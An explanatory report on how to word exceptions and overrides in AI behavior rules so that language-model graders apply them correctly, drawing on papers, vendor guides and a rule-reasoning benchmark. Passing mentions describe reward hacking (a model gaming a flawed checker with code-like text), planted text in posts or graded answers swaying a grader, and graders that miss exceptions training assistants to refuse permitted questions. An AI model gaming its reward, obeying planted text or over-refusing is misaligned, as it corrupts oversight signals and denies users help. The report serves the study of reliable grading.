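# Drafting exceptions in AI behavior rules so that language-model graders apply them reliably

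## How a grader applies a rule with an exception, and how it goes wrong

Companies that build AI assistants publish long documents on how those assistants should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. A behavior rule is one statement in such a document about something the assistant must or must not do. No staff could check every answer against every rule, so developers use a second language model, called the grader (or judge), for much of the checking. The grader receives an example of the assistant's behavior and a policy prompt containing the rules, definitions and output instructions. It returns a verdict on whether the example violates the rule.

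Many rules forbid something but allow it under a condition, and some forbid it again under a further condition. Graders often misapply these rules, and changing how people write them may fix part of the problem.

### How verdicts become training data

The verdicts a grader can give vary. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) lets the judge answer yes, no or unsure. *BMMS* (Rhodes and Singer, 2026) uses four labels: compliant, marginal, violation and not applicable. Liao and colleagues note that training pipelines typically give the judge one rule at a time and combine the verdicts into a reward.

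Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, is the best-known case. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes how a model answers a prompt, a copy of the model criticizes the answer under one randomly chosen principle, and the first model revises it. The revised answers become training examples. In a second phase, a model picks the better of two answers under a randomly chosen principle, and reinforcement learning uses those picks to make high-scoring answers more probable.

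*SIGMA* (Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method in which a model writes its own training prompts and produces 16 candidate answers to each. The same model then grades each candidate pass or fail on each of the eight sections of a Model Spec. In the filtering version, only candidates that pass all eight sections qualify, so one wrong "fail" excludes an otherwise perfect answer. The qualifying candidate that best meets a checklist for that prompt becomes the training example, and if none qualifies, the prompt is discarded. In the reinforcement-learning version, the checklist score is multiplied by the share of sections passed, so one wrong "fail" reduces an otherwise perfect answer's reward by an eighth.

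In *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026), on training AI agents to grant precise permissions to subagents, a judge model used as a filter rejected 1,542 of 4,413 generated examples, about 35%. A second judge model agreed with it on 91 of 100 sampled decisions. This agreement rate measures how much the outcome depends on the choice of judge, but not whether the decisions are correct, because both judges could make the same mistake.

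### A rule with an exception and an override

The following invented rule has a prohibition, an exception and an override, that is, a condition that cancels the exception:

> The assistant must not give medication dosing advice, unless it only repeats the dose printed on the product label. This exception does not apply if the medicine is for a child under 12.

Let P stand for "the answer gives dosing advice", E for "it only repeats the label" and X for "the medicine is for a child under 12". The exception protects an answer when E holds and X does not. An answer therefore violates the rule when P holds and that protection is absent:

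violation = P and (not E or X)

If P is false there is nothing to decide. If P is true, four cases remain.

| Only repeats the label (E) | Child under 12 (X) | Verdict | What the answer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Violation | Suggests a higher dose to an adult whose headache persists |
| No | Yes | Violation | Works out a dose for a four-year-old from body weight |
| Yes | No | Permitted | Repeats the printed adult dose to an adult |
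| Yes | Yes | Violation | Repeats the printed children's dose for an eight-year-old |

The patient's age makes no difference in the first two rows, because the exception doesn't cover an answer that goes beyond the label. In the last two, the assistant may copy the label equally faithfully, and only the patient's age separates a permitted answer from a violation. Zhang and colleagues build their training tasks in similar pairs of prompts, which differ only in one key fact that changes the right behavior, such as whether an agent has authorization.

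The table also helps diagnose a grader's mistakes. A grader that skips the exception gets the third row wrong, and one that skips the override gets the fourth row wrong. One that reads the second sentence as lifting the whole rule for children gets both the second and fourth rows wrong.

### Missed exceptions and wrongly granted exceptions

A missed exception occurs when the exception applies but the grader reports a violation. With the dosing rule, this can happen only in the third row. A wrongly granted exception occurs when the exception does not apply but the grader excuses the violation, which can happen in any of the other three rows. The usual term "false positive" is ambiguous here, because in work on training it means a bad answer that the checker accepts, while in content moderation it usually means a post that the system wrongly flags.

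Models that act on rules make the corresponding mistakes. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2026), in *ContextAdapt*, tested 12 models on professional norms in medicine, law, finance and national security. In the scenarios built around exceptions, 3.5% of the relevant responses followed the default rule although an exception applied, and 1.3% invoked an exception whose conditions weren't met. The models were choosing what to do rather than grading, so these figures can't be used as estimates for graders.

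The two errors damage training data differently. If the grader misses the exception for an adult who asks what the label says, it fails answers that repeat the label. It passes a refusal, which gives no dosing advice, unless another rule requires helpfulness. Training on this data then teaches the assistant to refuse a question it is allowed to answer. If the grader wrongly grants the exception, an answer that breaks the rule, such as one giving the printed dose for an eight-year-old, enters the training set as an example to imitate.

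Research on training suggests that wrong acceptances are more dangerous than wrong rejections. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) proves that when an imperfect checker picks the best of several candidates, wrong acceptances limit the quality that can be reached, while wrong rejections only slow progress toward that limit. For example, if half of all candidates comply and the checker accepts all of them plus 5% of the violations, then about 95% of the accepted answers comply (0.5 / (0.5 + 0.025)), and drawing more candidates does not raise that share.

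In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) found a similar asymmetry in reinforcement learning on arithmetic problems. They planted errors in an otherwise correct checker. When the checker rejected correct answers in a certain format, the model learned more slowly but reached a similar level. When it accepted any answer containing the word "python", the model learned to write code-like text with an arbitrary result, and its performance collapsed. The checker's initial error rate did not predict the outcome. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) also conclude that the structure of an error matters more than its rate.

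The milder part of this finding, though, probably does not carry over to behavior rules. A model that loses reward for writing a correct sum in one format can write it in another. But if a grader always misses an exception, it rejects the permitted behavior however the assistant words it. Generating more candidates will not help, and the easiest way for the assistant to avoid the penalty is to refuse.

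### Three causes of a wrong verdict

Evaluators find errors by comparing the grader's verdict with a reference label, the verdict they hold to be correct. A mismatch can have three causes. First, the grader may misread clear text, as when it permits an answer that repeats the printed dose for an eight-year-old, which the override plainly covers. Second, the text may be ambiguous. If an answer repeats the printed dose to an adult and adds that the tablets go down better with food, careful readers could disagree about whether it "only" repeats the dose. Third, the reference label may be wrong. If the annotator overlooked the override and labeled the eight-year-old's case "permitted", a grader that correctly reports a violation is marked wrong.

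He and colleagues make a related distinction between ambiguity in how people write a rule and ambiguity in how a model applies it, and argue that both affect the training signal. The two can be hard to tell apart in practice. In one scenario from Liao and colleagues, a user asks whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old, and the assistant calls it generally safe and suggests trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5, as judge, flagged a violation when given only the rule against regulated advice, but none when given the whole ruleset (judges tend to be more lenient when given many rules at once). The judge could have reasoned badly, or the surrounding rules could have made the text unclear. Training the judge and rewriting the rules each reduced such contradictions, so the researchers conclude that both causes contributed.

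Sometimes the exception is lost before grading starts. Rhodes and Singer extracted individual rules from longer documents, and in one case they kept a prohibition but dropped the clause that exempted a situation. A system that correctly relies on a dropped clause is graded as non-compliant, so the measured violation rate is too high.

Reference labels deserve as much scrutiny as graders. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), one language model produced the labels and screened them in a second pass, yet at least 3.5% of the labels in the test set remained contestable. *RankJudge* (2026) reports that the items hardest for judges were also the most likely to be ambiguous or wrongly labelled, and that a small model learned less from the hardest fifth of the items than from cleaner ones. Wrong labels are probably also more common among boundary cases, which are deliberately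 hard because they lie close to the line between violation and permitted content, though neither paper tested rules with exceptions. Liao and colleagues add that OpenAI's Model Spec has no "ground truth" behind it. Where no authority has settled a case, the reference label is just another interpretation of the rule.

Rewriting a rule should help when its text is unclear and may help when the grader misreads it, but it cannot correct a wrong label. Someone therefore has to re-read the rule and the example together to identify the problem before changing either.

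### Why overall accuracy hides these errors

Suppose a test set has 1,000 examples, and the assistant gives dosing advice in 200 of them. The exception covers 80 of these, and the other 120 are violations. The grader misses the exception in 8 of the 80, wrongly excuses 6 of the 120, and judges the remaining 800 examples correctly. With 14 errors, its overall accuracy is 98.6%, but it still marks 10% of the permitted answers to label questions as violations.

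Accuracy can stay high even when a grader handles exceptions badly. A grader that ignores the exception altogether but is otherwise perfect makes 80 errors and still scores 92%. If 10 of the 120 violations are printed doses for young children, a grader that makes only the 10 errors of missing the override every time scores 99%, which is better than the grader in the first example. Improvements are just as hard to see. Halving the missed exceptions from 8 to 4 raises accuracy by 0.4 percentage points, far less than the 3.5% of labels that were open to dispute in the study of model-made labels.

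Real evaluations show the same effect. *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for judges of computer-use tasks, scores each judge separately on successful and failed tasks because plain accuracy hides how a judge errs. Most of the judges accepted failures far too readily. In Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi's main dataset, pairs of judges gave the same verdict on 90.7% to 95.3% of the answers, but Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement expected by chance, was only 0.40 to 0.58. Nearly all the answers were appropriate, so two judges could agree most of the time without agreeing on the difficult ones.

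The solution is to count exception cases separately. *AdaGuard* (2026) partly does this with a scoring guide that gives a policy grader's reasoning a separate mark for recognizing exceptions. But a policy without exceptions automatically earns full marks, so an average over many such policies would again overstate how well the grader handles exceptions.

### Four drafting choices and the evidence for them

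A policy writer may be able to reduce these errors in four ways. The writer can put the exception next to the prohibition, as in the dosing rule, instead of in a later list of exemptions. They can state which rule takes precedence when two apply, for example when another rule requires the assistant to answer every question about a product's packaging. They can word conditions positively, with "the patient is 12 or older" instead of "the patient is not under 12". They can also define terms such as "dosing advice" and "only repeats" in the policy prompt and use them only as defined.

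Policy writers and vendors recommend what practitioners believe works, usually without measuring it. Benchmarks can show that graders make errors on exceptions, but not whether different wording would have prevented them.

To test whether wording affects a grader's verdicts, someone has to change the wording and keep everything else the same. Liao and colleagues gave six judge models the same 500 scenarios and compared their verdicts on a rule alone with their verdicts on the same rule among 56 others, so a shift in a judge's verdicts suggests that the surrounding rules caused it. A controlled experiment like this supports a causal claim, at least for the models and rules tested. Before-and-after revisions are closer to what policy teams do, but a revision often changes several things at once, which makes it hard to tell which change made the difference. After He and colleagues revised ambiguous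 rules, a panel of model interpreters agreed with one another more often on 5,000 scenarios drawn from real chatbot conversations. But agreement would also rise if the whole panel settled on the same wrong reading of an exception.

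## What policy writers and vendors advise

Most published advice on writing rules for language-model graders comes from content moderation, where companies have long employed people to apply written policies to posts. The advisers are experts who have drafted policies for very large platforms or built graders themselves, but few report measurements, and they contradict one another on exceptions.

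### Sieves, exclusions and repetition

Willner and Chakrabarti (2024), in *Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification*, gave six tips for writing a policy that an off-the-shelf model can apply. Willner had led trust and safety at OpenAI, and Chakrabarti had led the civic integrity team at Facebook. They drew on that experience and their own experiments, but they published only judgments, not figures. For example, they wrote that policies without Markdown formatting "generally yield worse results".

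They compare a policy to a series of sieves. The model works through the categories in order, and content that fits one category never reaches the next. They therefore put the most common categories first, which in moderation often means describing allowed content before prohibited content. More important categories can also move up. A narrow category goes before the broader one that contains it, so child sexual abuse material comes before sexual content.

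These ordering tips can conflict when an exception has an override. Under the dosing rule, the assistant may repeat a printed dose, but not for a child under 12. If the policy opens with allowed content and lists "answers that only repeat the label" there, the printed dose for an eight-year-old falls into that sieve, and the grader wrongly grants the exception. Placing narrow categories before broad ones avoids this:

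1. The answer gives no dosing advice: permitted.
2. It gives dosing advice for a child under 12: violation.
3. It only repeats the label: permitted.
4. It gives any other dosing advice: violation.

A grader that stops at the first match gets every case right. Willner and Chakrabarti don't discuss overrides, but in a policy built from sieves, an override has to come before the exception it cancels. People usually write them in the opposite order.

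Their worked example is a hate-speech policy with four categories: HS0 (not hateful), HS1 (hate crime text, the most severe), HS2 (dehumanizing text) and HS3 (hateful language in a context that explains it). HS1 lists its exclusions before its inclusions because most content will normally fall outside the category. Each exclusion names an act and the people it targets, then ends with "is not HS1 Hate Crime Text and should not receive the text classification HS1". The next exclusion repeats nearly all of this wording for a different act. Threats of violence, of discrimination and of property damage each get a full sentence about unprotected targets and another about protected ones.

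Willner and Chakrabarti explain that listing both sides shows the model the "inner" and "outer" contours of a category. They give no separate reason for the word-for-word repetition, but its likely benefit is that each line includes its own conditions and verdict, so the model doesn't have to combine it with a heading or an earlier sentence. They admit that such policies take a lot of work to maintain and can be hard for people to read.

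The example itself has slips of this kind. A line stating that threats of genocide against unprotected groups are *not* HS1 appears under the heading for what HS1 includes. A grader may still read the line correctly because the exclusion is explicit, but the heading contradicts it. HS3 functions partly as an exception, since it covers people who quote hateful language to explain a situation. But when several hateful categories apply, the model must choose the most severe. If a grader decides that a post reporting a dehumanizing insult fits both HS2 and HS3, it must label the post HS2 despite the context.

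Willner and Chakrabarti also define simple terms first and build others from them. They use "protected characteristic" to define "protected class", which then helps define "derogatory slur". They put a defined term in bold every time it appears. They warn that without an explicit list of protected groups, a model may overlook gender or extend protection to hobbyists. They prefer several small categories to one large one because a writer can then see which category is causing the model's errors.

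Both men now have a commercial interest in the subject. According to Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation*, they later founded a startup that provides language-model moderation to platforms. Willner (2026), in *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale*, identifies himself as a co-founder of Zentropi and calls policy interpretation, rather than scale, the hardest part of the work. *CoPE* (2025) introduces the company's CoPE model, a small language model built to apply whatever content policy a developer supplies. The 2024 tips were for general-purpose models of that time, so they may matter less for a model trained to apply supplied policies.

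### The guide to gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI also has an open-weight model for this job, gpt-oss-safeguard, which reasons about a developer's written policy before it gives a verdict. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, prepared with ROOST, a publisher of open-source safety tools, recommends a policy prompt in four parts: instructions, definitions, criteria and examples. The template lists the criteria for VIOLATES first, then those for SAFE. Four to six short examples follow, which OpenAI wants close to the line between violating and safe content.

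The template has no separate place for exceptions, so they end up in the SAFE list, away from the prohibition. Suppose VIOLATES contains "gives dosing advice" and "gives dosing advice for a child under 12", while SAFE contains "only repeats the label". An answer that repeats the adult dose from the label matches both lists. OpenAI advises stating which policy takes precedence in a conflict, but neither ranking works here. If SAFE takes precedence, the grader allows an answer that repeats the label dose for an eight-year-old, and if VIOLATES does, the grader never applies the exception. The writer has to put the full conditions into each entry, for example "only repeats the label dose, for a patient aged 12 or older".

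OpenAI also tells writers to avoid words such as "generally" and "usually", which it expects to cause false positives or confusion. A rule that the assistant "generally" must not give dosing advice implies that there are exceptions but doesn't define them. The policy should require human review of truly ambiguous cases. A developer producing training data could do the same or leave those examples out.

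OpenAI reports that the model gives reasonable output with policies of about 10,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), but that "early testing" suggests 400 to 600 is optimal. It publishes no data from that testing and advises developers to experiment. It also reports "small but meaningful degradations in accuracy" when a prompt contains additional policies, but doesn't give their size. The direction of this effect is consistent with the experiment by Liao and colleagues, in which judges became more lenient when they saw many rules at once.

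### The teen safety policies as a specimen

In March 2026 OpenAI released six ready-made policies for this model, covering risks to teenagers such as violent content and dangerous challenges. In *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), OpenAI credits outside organizations, including Common Sense Media, with helping to refine the edge cases. It calls the policies a starting point and gives no accuracy figures for them.

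The policy on dangerous activities is closer to a behavior rule than most moderation policies are, because it lists things "the assistant must not" do. It starts with definitions, then covers allowed content (DC0), promotion (DC1), instruction (DC2) and dangerous at-home procedures (DC3). OpenAI's own template uses the reverse order, but the spam policy in the user guide also puts allowed content first.

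DC0 permits educational or critical discussion of a dangerous challenge "without enough detail to mimic". The limit is in the same sentence as the exception, so a grader is unlikely to miss it. Some of the examples are also nearly matched pairs. "Where can I buy Benadryl?" is DC0, but adding "to try the challenge" makes it DC2. An answer that introduces ear-piercing instructions as "safety-first steps" is DC3, which shows the grader that a cautious tone isn't enough to qualify for the exception.

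The closing section on ambiguity ends by stating that educational or safety-focused discussion "remains DC0", without repeating the limit on detail. A grader relying on that line could excuse a safety lecture that includes usable instructions. The spam policy lowers unclear cases by one level of severity, but its levels are SP0, SP2, SP3 and SP4, so it doesn't define what an unclear SP2 becomes.

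A developer who wants to grade only the assistant's answers would also have to sort the examples, since some are user questions and others are replies. The dangerous-activities policy is roughly 800 words, longer than the 400 to 600 tokens that OpenAI suggests.

### Definitions in Anthropic's moderation guide

Anthropic's guide to content moderation with Claude first lists only category names, such as "Conspiracy Theories" and "Specialized Advice", then adds a definition to each. The definitions change Claude's verdict on one comment, which says it is a great time to invest in gold. Claude allows the comment when it sees only the names, but flags it once the definition of "Specialized Advice" mentions guidance on investments.

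This is the closest the vendors' guidance comes to a before-and-after result, but it concerns a single comment. Anthropic presents the definitions as an improvement, yet the guide's own test data lists the gold comment among those a platform should allow, so by that label the definition introduced an error. The new definition covers casual remarks as well as real advice. The prompt has no section for exceptions, where a writer could exempt such remarks, and no instruction for conflicts between categories.

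Anthropic recommends building a test set that includes edge cases and tracking precision and recall. Precision falls when the grader flags permitted content, and recall falls when it misses violations, so tracking both at least distinguishes the two kinds of error.

The guide also warns that Claude may flag explicit material on an adult website even when the prompt permits it, because Anthropic has trained its models to treat some content as dangerous. A grader can therefore fail to apply even a clear exception, and rewording the exception may not help.

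### Policy languages with a place for exceptions

Some systems replace free prose with a small formal language, which fixes where an exception goes. Moonbounce, a moderation vendor that was formerly Clavata according to Preqin's *Moonbounce Inc*, has writers put exceptions in an UNLESS block. In its syntax, the dosing rule might read:

```
"gives medication dosing advice"
UNLESS {
  "only repeats the dose printed on the label"
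    AND NOT "for a child under 12"
}
```

The nesting makes clear that the override limits only the exception. It doesn't define the conditions, so the model must still decide whether an answer "only repeats" the label.

The position of an exception still matters in such a language. In one of Moonbounce's examples, a label for sports has an exception for baseball. If the UNLESS block is inside the label's braces, the exception applies only to sports. If the block is outside them, Moonbounce explains, the exception applies to the entire policy, so a remark about drinking beer at a baseball game is also exempt from a separate label for drinking. But in *General syntax of policies*, Moonbounce says that UNLESS applies to the label immediately before it, in which case the drinking label would still match. Moonbounce's *Writing signals* describes an editor that holds one label at a time, so the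 question of which labels an exception covers doesn't arise there.

In L4, a programming language for legal rules, an exception introduced by "UNLESS" always covers the whole expression before it. Legalese's *UNLESS* defines "A OR B UNLESS C" as "(A OR B) AND NOT C". English has no such convention, so if a rule forbids dosing advice or a diagnosis "unless the answer only repeats the label", a reader has to guess whether the exception covers both.

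Clavata's earlier documentation called the block EXCEPT WHEN. *Components of a policy* has an example that keeps "light trash talk" out of a harassment label, and in *Creating rules* the company warned that careless exceptions could let harmful content through. Clavata later added a way to rank labels. According to its *Label Prioritization and Taxonomies*, customers had asked for a way to specify that label B should never be true when label A is. None of this documentation includes a test of whether the blocks or rankings reduce errors.

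Other designers decided against exceptions. In *Moderator*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) built a system that modifies an image generator to make it less likely to produce forbidden pictures. Their first policy language had the form "moderate [content] when [context] unless [exceptions]", modeled on rules such as Facebook's ban on images of visible internal organs, which exempts medical settings. As they tried more cases, they found that a language listing both forbidden and allowed content "can easily lead to policy conflicts", so they removed the "unless" clause. In the final version, administrators specify the objects, actions and styles to moderate, the method (removing, replacing or pixelating them) and the purpose.

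A writer can often do the same with a behavior rule. The dosing rule becomes two prohibitions, one on dosing advice that goes beyond the label and one on dosing advice for a child under 12. Together they forbid the same answers as the original and leave no exception for a grader to miss. Wang and colleagues didn't test whether graders apply the pair more reliably. Their user studies evaluated the finished system without comparing it to the version with "unless", and that system edits an image model's weights instead of judging text.

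In *Block denied topics to help remove harmful content*, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, tells developers who define a forbidden topic, "Don't define negative topics or exceptions." Its example of what not to write is "All contents except medical information." AWS gives no explanation or measurement. A topic definition is limited to 200 characters, but the dosing rule would fit, so length can't be the whole reason.

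### Where the advice conflicts

The table compares the sources on the four drafting choices.

| Source | Exception | Precedence | Positive wording | Definitions | Measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willner and Chakrabarti | Exclusions first in each category | Order of categories, then severity | No advice; the example relies on "is not" | Define key terms and bold them | No figures |
| OpenAI | In a SAFE list after the violations | State which policy wins | No advice | Separate section | "Early testing" of length, no data |
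| Anthropic | No advice | No advice | No advice | Define each category | One changed verdict |
| Moonbounce | UNLESS block | PRIORITY line | No advice; NOT is available | Replace vague words with specific phrases | None |
| AWS | Not allowed in a topic definition | No advice | No negative definitions | One precise definition per topic | None |
| Wang and colleagues | Removed from the language | No ranking in the policy text | Policies name what to moderate, not what to allow | No separate definitions | None for this choice |

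The vendors come closest to agreement on definitions. Only AWS warns against negative wording, and its warning is about whole topics, so it is little help with a single condition such as "not under 12".

Willner and Chakrabarti put exclusions before violations, while OpenAI's template puts violations first. OpenAI's finished policies also put exclusions first, so the template's order looks more like a convention than a finding. The sieve argument depends on the grader stopping at the first category that fits. A reasoning model that considers both lists before answering should be less sensitive to their order, though neither source reports a test of this.

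The disagreement about length is harder to set aside. In Willner and Chakrabarti's example, HS1 is one of four categories and takes up about 400 words, which is most or all of the length OpenAI suggests for a whole policy. OpenAI does recommend some repetition, but of the output format, which it says to put near the top of the prompt and again before the examples. A writer who wants to follow both could restate conditions only where an exception depends on them and keep the rest short, though neither this compromise nor the advice it combines has been tested.

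### What human moderation adds

Human moderators have usually had more than the policy to work from. According to *Setting Up a Content Moderator for Success*, from TSPA, a professional association for trust and safety staff, operations teams first translate a policy into "enforcement guidelines" and then train moderators. In notes on a Harvard class on AI safety, Yang and Crosier Samuel describe reporting that contractors who moderated Facebook had to follow community guidelines, a 15,000-word document of "Known Questions" and updates from internal tools. The updates sometimes arrived late, which caused mistakes. A language-model grader has only its policy prompt and its training, so it cannot apply an exception that exists only in a separate document or in the habits of experienced staff.

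But extra guidance doesn't always produce agreement. The class discussed a Facebook post that pictured and quoted the Nazi leader Joseph Goebbels. Moderators had removed it under a policy against praising, supporting or representing dangerous organizations. Users appealed, saying the post was meant to criticize false information. Some students questioned whether the policy prohibited the post, and some argued that Meta's exception for educational and documentary material applied. The class split almost evenly, and Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals, overturned the removal.

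Policy writers can settle some hard cases before a grader sees them. Vys' *Part 1* describes a policy on suicide and self-harm content for teenagers, which the company wrote with Zentropi. It assigns each type of content to one of four zones, from immediate removal to unrestricted display. Vys wrote one version for ages 13 to 15 and another for ages 13 to 17, deciding each category again for the second. For instance, posts expressing active suicidal thoughts are removed under the first version but get a warning and reduced visibility under the second. Because the versions are separate, neither needs an exception for age, but someone must know the user's age to choose between them.

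Vys also labeled more than 1,100 items by hand under both policies. It added extra examples of content that must always be removed, because a random sample would have had too few to test. Exceptions need extra examples too, because they are also rare in ordinary data. The article reports no accuracy results, so it shows how one might test such a policy but not whether this one works.

### The objection that a prompt is not enough

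Giving a general-purpose model a policy and asking it to moderate is called "policy-as-prompt". *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) examines the technical and organizational challenges of the approach. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, argue that the approach is not stable enough by itself, however well-written the policy is.

One reason Neumann and colleagues give is that a moderation prompt sits in a "prompt stack". The company that built the model may have given it other instructions that take priority, so a rule that looks firm is one of several instructions that may conflict. Users can also plant text in a post to manipulate the model. Neumann and colleagues want developers to run sensitivity analyses, which check how changes to a prompt alter the model's judgments, and to let people appeal decisions. They support their case with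 earlier research and report no experiment of their own.

The objection applies only partly to grading AI behavior. A laboratory that uses its own model to grade its own assistant controls the whole system, and the assistant doesn't need an appeals process. But the answer being graded can still contain text that sways the grader, and training rewards the assistant for answers that pass. Sensitivity analysis is at least as useful here, since a verdict that changes when someone rephrases an exception without changing its meaning can't be a reliable training signal.

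A small experiment in the Harvard class also suggests that prompt wording has a limited effect. Yang and Crosier Samuel report that Hugh Van Deventer compared two versions of an eight-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, one with extra safety training, under system prompts ranging from nothing to 30 rules. The models tended to refuse more harmless requests under sparse prompts, but the differences between models were much larger than those between prompts. The experiment measured refusals rather than verdicts, so a grader might respond more strongly to its prompt. Even so, choosing a different grader could matter more than rewriting the rule.

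## Benchmarks that count exception errors

Counting exception errors requires cases whose verdict depends on the exception. For *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) wrote 225 scenarios in which a person or an insurance claim either meets a set of written rules or doesn't. The model receives the full text of the rules and a list of facts, such as the applicant's age, and decides whether the applicant is eligible.

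A grader's job is similar, but it also has to work out the facts. This benchmark gives each condition as a number, a category, or a yes or no, so models never have to decide whether an answer "only repeats" a label. The results therefore mostly measure how well models read and combine the conditions of a rule.

All three authors are affiliated with Aethis, a company that develops a rule engine and is piloting it with immigration solicitors. They compare that engine with the language models, so they have a commercial interest in the models' failures. They have published the scenarios, prompts and results, which lets others check the comparison.

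### Shallow rules and nested rules

Two of the four domains come from real UK naturalization rules, on knowledge of life in the UK (56 scenarios) and on English (43). These rules mostly offer alternative ways to qualify. For example, an applicant meets the life-in-the-UK requirement by passing the test, being under 18, being 65 or older, or having a medical exemption. The other two domains are an invented statute on certifying spacecraft crews (68 scenarios) and an invented construction insurance policy (58) that imitates clauses from the London market.

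The spacecraft statute contains this chain:

- An applicant needs at least 500 flight hours and a pilot's license.
- An applicant aged 60 or over is exempt from that requirement.
- Orbital missions cancel the age exemption.
- An applicant with at least 1,000 flight hours is always exempt.

The first three lines have the same structure as the dosing rule: a rule, an exception and an override. The fourth adds a separate exception that nothing cancels. If R stands for the hours and license, S for being 60 or over, O for an orbital mission and V for 1,000 hours, an applicant passes this part of the statute when:

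R or (S and not O) or V

Simpson and colleagues ran each scenario three times and took the majority verdict. They tested most models in March 2026 and repeated some of the tests in April.

| Model | English rules | Spacecraft, March | Spacecraft, April |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 43 of 43 | 68 of 68 | Not repeated |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Not tested | Not tested | 68 of 68 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43 of 43 | 61 of 68 | 67 of 68 |
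| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43 of 43 | 62 of 68 | 60 of 68 |
| GPT-5-mini | 42 of 43 | 51 of 68 | Not repeated |
| GPT-5-nano | 21 of 43 | 22 of 48 (shorter set) | Not repeated |

The three frontier models in the March test made no mistakes on the English rules, but two of them made some on the spacecraft statute. GPT-5-nano failed half of the English scenarios, so a developer who uses a very cheap model as a grader may see exception errors even on shallow rules.

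These domains differ in more than nesting, though. The real immigration rules may have been in the models' training data, while the spacecraft statute was new to them. Simpson and colleagues also wrote 20 of the 68 spacecraft scenarios after seeing where models failed, which makes that set harder than an ordinary sample.

The insurance policy gives better evidence about nesting because one text contains both shallow and deep cases. The policy never pays to repair a defective part, but it pays for damage that the part's failure causes to other property. It pays for "access damage", meaning damage done to reach the defect, only if the project is worth at least £100 million. Even then, it excludes access damage for design defects unless the project is worth at least £500 million.

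On 11 scenarios from this chain, GPT-5.3 gave 7 correct verdicts. It handled the absolute exclusion and the simple exceptions correctly, and all four errors came in cases where it had to work through several levels. GPT-4.1-mini got 5 right and GPT-5.4 got 10. Eleven scenarios are too few to give a precise accuracy rate (the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.3 runs from 35% to 85%). But because GPT-5.3 read the same policy throughout, differences in subject or drafting style can't explain why it failed mainly on the deeper cases.

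### Errors in one direction

In March, every wrong verdict in the main tests was a rejection of an eligible applicant or a valid claim, and most of these errors were missed exceptions. For example, on all three runs, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 rejected a 59-year-old applicant with 1,000 flight hours and no license, who qualifies through the last line of the chain.

Simpson and colleagues think the models wrongly tie the 1,000-hour exemption to age, but this doesn't fit all of their results. Sonnet 4.6 rejected a 25-year-old with 1,500 hours every time and accepted a 22-year-old with 1,001 hours every time, although both qualify under the same exemption and neither is near 60.

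In one error that didn't involve a missed exception, Opus 4.6 rejected a 60-year-old on an orbital mission who had 999 hours and a license. The orbital mission cancels the age exemption, but this applicant didn't need it because 999 hours and a license satisfy the basic requirement. Opus 4.6 may have treated the loss of an exemption as a disqualification. A grader could make the same mistake with any override, so a test set should include cases where the exception doesn't apply but the behavior is still permitted.

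Simpson and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 ten more attempts at each of the seven scenarios it had failed, and it got none of the 70 right. If its chance of success was the same in all seven scenarios, that chance was below about 4.2% (with 95% confidence). Some developers sample a grader several times and take the majority verdict to reduce random errors, but this can't correct an error that the grader makes every time.

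### An instruction that added more errors than it removed

Simpson and colleagues tried to reduce exception errors by changing the prompt while leaving the statute unchanged. In an enhanced prompt, they told the model to evaluate each exemption independently and warned it about exception chains.

With the enhanced prompt, Opus 4.6 wrongly rejected 4 eligible applicants, down from 7 with the plain prompt, but it also approved 20 ineligible ones, up from none. Its accuracy on the 68 scenarios fell from 89.7% to 64.7%. GPT-5.4 made no errors with the plain prompt and one with the enhanced prompt.

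Only some of the 20 wrong approvals are wrongly granted exceptions in the strict sense, such as those for applicants over 60 whom Opus 4.6 exempted on orbital missions. The model also approved people with 499 flight hours, one short of the requirement, and people with expired medical certificates. The instruction seems to have made the model more lenient in general, as well as more willing to apply exemptions.

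Simpson and colleagues describe the instruction as accurate and conclude that the model has no stable internal representation of the chain, but the instruction's wording could explain part of the result. The 1,000-hour exemption is independent of the other conditions, while the age exemption depends on the type of mission. A model that evaluates the age exemption "independently" may fail to apply the line that cancels it. Similarly, a grader told to check the dosing rule's exception on its own could permit the printed dose for an eight-year-old.

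Wrong acceptances tend to do more damage in training data, so this exchange of errors is worse there than the drop in accuracy suggests. A team that tested the new prompt only on the seven known failures would probably have seen an improvement and adopted it.

Simpson and colleagues tested only one enhanced prompt. As of July 2026, they had planned but not run a comparison of three others: one with worked examples, one that asks the model to criticize its own answer, and one that has it evaluate each route separately before combining them. The plan uses the seven known failures and three control scenarios, but three controls may be too few. The enhanced prompt led to wrong approvals in 20 of 61 scenarios that Opus 4.6 had previously judged correctly, and three controls drawn at random from those 61 would miss all 20 about 30% of the time.

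Examples in a prompt can also shift verdicts. In a separate test on LegalBench, a public collection of legal reasoning tasks, GPT-5.4 judged whether contract clauses contained a promise not to sue. With the benchmark's standard prompt, which includes worked examples, it answered "yes" to 304 of 308 clauses. On the 154 clauses set aside for evaluation, removing the examples raised its accuracy from 53.9% to 92.9%. This result covers only one task and one model. Still, OpenAI's guide recommends four to six examples in every policy prompt, and writers who follow it should check that the examples don't push the grader toward one answer.

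### Scores that changed within weeks

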